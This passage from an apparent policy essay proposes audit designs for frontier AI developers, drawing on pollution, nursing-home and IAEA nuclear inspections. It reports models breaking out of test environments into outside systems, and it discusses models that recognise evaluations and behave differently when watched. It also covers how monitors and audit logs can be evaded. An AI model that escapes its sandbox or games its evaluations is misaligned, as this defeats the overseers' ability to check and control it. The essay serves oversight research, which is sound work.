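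The small number of firms makes this condition easier to meet than in most industries. A regulator with ten developers would need only 40 visits a year to inspect each one four times on random dates. Each developer would have about an 8% chance of a visit each week, close to the peak that nursing homes face late in their inspection cycle. The regulator would have to keep the visits secret, though. In a small industry where people often know each other, news of a visit to one developer could reach the others within hours, so the regulator should choose each developer's dates independently.

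### Penalties and the gain from a faster release

Gujarat's pollution board changed the behaviour of its worst polluters because it could close them and sometimes did. The fines in the AI laws are small compared with what a developer can earn by releasing a model sooner. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $385 million a week. If skipping a safety test raised one week's revenue by 1%, a company of that size would gain $3.85 million. The maximum fine in Illinois is $3 million for a repeat violation, so the fine would not outweigh the gain even if the company were certain to be caught.

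The same fines may be large enough to enforce cheaper duties. If closing off a test environment takes an engineer two days, the developer saves a few thousand dollars by not doing it. A 5% chance of a $1 million fine costs $50,000 on average. The fines in Illinois could therefore encourage inexpensive precautions like this one while having little effect on release decisions. Europe's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is large enough to affect both, if the Commission is willing to use it.

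Lawsuits also give developers a reason to comply. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can cost far more than a fine and drive away customers. But it usually follows visible harm, so it gives a developer less reason to correct faults that nobody outside the company has noticed.

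Commercial pressure can also affect how a company assesses its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, said its old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. A fine for breaking a safety framework does not deter a company from weakening the framework first. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

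### Who picks the auditor, and who comes back

Pollution fell in Gujarat after researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

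Having few developers makes this problem worse. An auditor in Gujarat that lost one client could look for another among thousands of plants. If an AI auditor has five possible clients and offends one, it loses a fifth of its market, and the other four may hear about it. The pool of auditors is small too. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety. A state could still assign auditors at random from a short list and pay them from a levy on developers.

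Re-inspection is also weak. Nursing homes can expect inspectors to return within months to check their corrections. Illinois requires the auditor's report to include recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026), but it does not require anyone to return before the next yearly audit. By then the developer may have replaced the faulty system, so the new auditor could not tell whether staff had learned anything. A re-inspection after a few weeks would be more informative, especially if it also covered newly built systems.

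### Surprise in the sample

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside organizations' computers in 2026. Anthropic's models did so through test machines mistakenly left connected to the internet, and OpenAI's exploited an unknown software flaw. The duty to isolate test environments is therefore a good one for a trial audit. Failures are clearly linked to harm, an auditor can check the isolation, and staff can get it wrong every time they set up a new test.

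Suppose a developer records the configuration of every test environment in a log that nobody can alter. An auditor announces her visit a month ahead. When she arrives, she picks 30 past configurations at random and checks whether each was properly sealed.

If 10% of all configurations were faulty, the chance that all 30 the auditor draws are sound would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. She would therefore have a 96% chance of finding at least one fault. If only 2% were faulty, her chance would fall to 45%.

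| Share of configurations that were faulty | Chance that 30 draws include a fault | Draws needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 22 |
| 5% | 79% | 45 |
| 2% | 45% | 114 |
| 1% | 26% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,302 |

*Calculated for a log much larger than the sample.*

Although the audit date is public, the developer gains almost nothing from the month's notice. It can correct today's test environments, but not the ones it used in March, and it does not know which of them the auditor will sample.

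Nuclear inspectors already choose samples this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a formula that allows for the size of the stock:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number of defective items the inspectors want to be able to detect, β is the highest chance they accept of missing all D, and n is the number of items they must check, rounded up. If 20 of 1,000 configurations were faulty, an auditor who accepts a 10% chance of missing them all would need to check 109. The agency commonly aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection, depending on the situation.

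The IAEA also separates the chance of selecting a bad item from the chance of recognising it. If the auditor overlooks one in five of the faulty configurations she draws, her chance of finding a fault with 30 draws drops from 96% to 92% in the first case and from 45% to 38% in the second.

This kind of audit deters general carelessness better than a single deliberate lapse. If the log holds 1,000 configurations, each has only a 3% chance of being among the 30 sampled. A manager who deliberately broke a rule once before an important release could therefore expect to benefit unless the penalty was more than about 33 times the gain.

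An auditor's chance of finding a problem also depends on what she samples. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. An auditor who checked 30 of those runs at random for break-ins would have had about a 1 in 780 chance of finding one. More of the runs may have had the same open connection but a model that didn't use it, so an auditor who checked the connections would have had a better chance. She should also sample each contractor's test environments separately, because one contractor's mistake may affect all of its own tests and no other contractor's.

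Software can sometimes make sampling unnecessary. Anthropic identified all three incidents the day after it began its review, although the earliest, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. If a program can check every entry, the auditor can use her sample only to test the program and to examine questions that need human judgement, such as whether an employee had a good reason for access.

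Even a perfect check of the configurations would have missed OpenAI's problem, because an environment can be set up as intended and still contain an unknown flaw. To find such flaws, a developer needs skilled people who try to break out of the environment. An auditor can check whether and how often they tried, and what the developer did about the results.

The method also depends on a complete log. Managers at Upper Big Branch falsified the mine's record books, and a random sample of false records would have been useless. An auditor could compare the log with records that the developer has other reasons to keep accurate, such as its bills for computing time, and ask about any test that appears in only one of them. But even with the access that Illinois guarantees, an auditor cannot sample records that the developer never kept.

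Nuclear inspections also offer a partial solution to this. At some plants, the operator frequently declares, typically every day, what material the plant has received, shipped or processed, and sends these declarations to a "mailbox" that the IAEA controls. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on a random date and compare the plant with the declarations, so the operator has to commit to its account before it knows what they will check. An AI developer could send its auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log later. The auditor would learn nothing about the log's contents until she asked to see a particular entry.

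### Unannounced access at enrichment plants

Developers object that surprise visits could expose their secrets. Nuclear inspectors face the same objection at uranium enrichment plants, where pipes connect thousands of centrifuges. An operator could rearrange a plant that makes reactor fuel to produce material for bombs, so inspectors need to see the pipes. But the centrifuge design is commercially valuable and could help other countries build weapons.

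The compromise, called limited-frequency unannounced access, applies to centrifuge plants declared to enrich uranium to no more than 5%. The agency gives a week's notice of an ordinary routine inspection at such a plant. Under this arrangement, inspectors can enter the cascade hall at short notice and look for new valves, rearranged pipes or places where someone could withdraw material. They can also measure radiation, take samples and check seals.

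The IAEA's guidance for plant designers describes how operators protect their secrets during these visits. Inspectors may follow a fixed route that shows them the piping they need to see while barriers hide sensitive equipment. Operators may use curtains or covers only when restricting access to the location cannot solve the problem. Sensitive drawings can stay at the plant in storage sealed by both the IAEA and the government. The country approves inspectors beforehand, so plants don't have to vet them on arrival.

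The compromise works only if secrecy has limits. The agreements that allow such restrictions elsewhere in a country's nuclear programme let a government ask for them, but only if the agency can still obtain credible assurance that nothing illicit is going on.

A similar visit to an AI developer could cover the incident log, the current test environments and the list of people with access to the model weights. The auditor would not need to see the weights or the training methods. The company could approve a group of auditors in advance but would not choose which of them came or when.

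Nuclear inspectors can check an operator's records against physical evidence, because uranium can be weighed and leaves traces on surfaces, while an AI auditor mostly sees what the developer's own computers display. Nuclear inspections also rest on international agreements, whereas no American law yet provides for surprise visits to AI developers. The IAEA's documents describe how inspectors work but don't measure how much surprise improves compliance.

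### Models that recognise a test

Surprise is even harder to achieve when an auditor tests the model itself. An unannounced audit may surprise the staff, but the model responds to the text it is given, and that text may look like a test whenever the audit happens.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to tell them apart. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

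These figures measure what models can do when asked, not whether they notice a test unprompted and act on it. Evidence on whether they act on it is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers and found that the bias fell sharply when each prompt included a sentence identifying it as part of an evaluation. Without that sentence, most of the models showed few clear signs of suspecting a test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

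*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was aligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. A model that suspects a test could behave better than usual, as American hospitals seem to during surveys. Li and colleagues point out that it could also behave worse, because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

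An auditor can partly get around this by examining records of real use, much as researchers used payroll records to study nursing homes on ordinary days. That would require strong protection for customers' private conversations, and dangerous requests may be too rare to appear in a modest sample. Another method is to alter the model's internal activity during the test. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and found that altering its internal activity made it behave as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, and although it worked on a model trained for an experiment, it may not work on all others.

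### Continuous monitoring and resident evaluators

If practices change within weeks and visit dates are easy to guess, a regulator could replace visits with continuous monitoring. The argument is similar to the one for continuous air monitoring, and it is stronger where serious harm can happen quickly. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculate that an operator who rearranged one-eighth of a large enrichment plant could produce 17 "significant quantities" of weapons-usable uranium a month, each roughly enough for a bomb. A monthly visit could therefore come too late. They recommend unattended instruments that alert inspectors, who can then follow up immediately.

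AI developers could likewise use software to alert an outside monitor whenever a test machine connects to the internet or someone copies a large part of a model's weights. These simple alarms would reveal little about how the model works. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that in November 2026 California recommended ongoing oversight requirements for developers.

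Resident evaluators can notice things that software would miss, such as a manager who discourages staff from reporting problems. They are also affordable in this industry, since posting two at each of ten developers would take 20 people, whereas OSHA could never post anyone permanently at 8 million workplaces.

OpenAI has taken a step in this direction. According to ITPro, it has signed agreements with four outside organizations and promised them access to unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and its researchers, depending on the task. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and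 Goodfire will analyse models during training. OpenAI describes these projects as a first phase, to be followed by longer stays inside the company.

However, OpenAI chose all four. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. An evaluator who helps fix a model may later find it awkward to report that the fix failed. The auditor who had advised Jensen Farms on its equipment was in a similar position.

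People who share an office for years also tend to become less critical of each other. Florida's restaurant inspectors recorded far fewer violations once they knew a restaurant. Resident evaluators may depend on the goodwill of colleagues who decide which meetings they attend. Permanent access creates a security risk, because every account gives a thief another way to reach the model.

Monitoring software also has weaknesses. Some American air monitors collected less data on days with pollution alerts, and a developer could similarly stage an outage in the week before a release. Too many false alarms would lead the people watching to ignore them. A regulator could treat unexplained gaps in the data as violations and rotate the resident evaluators every year or two. It could also send a second team, which the developer neither chose nor paid, to re-check a random share of the evaluators' findings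 without notice.
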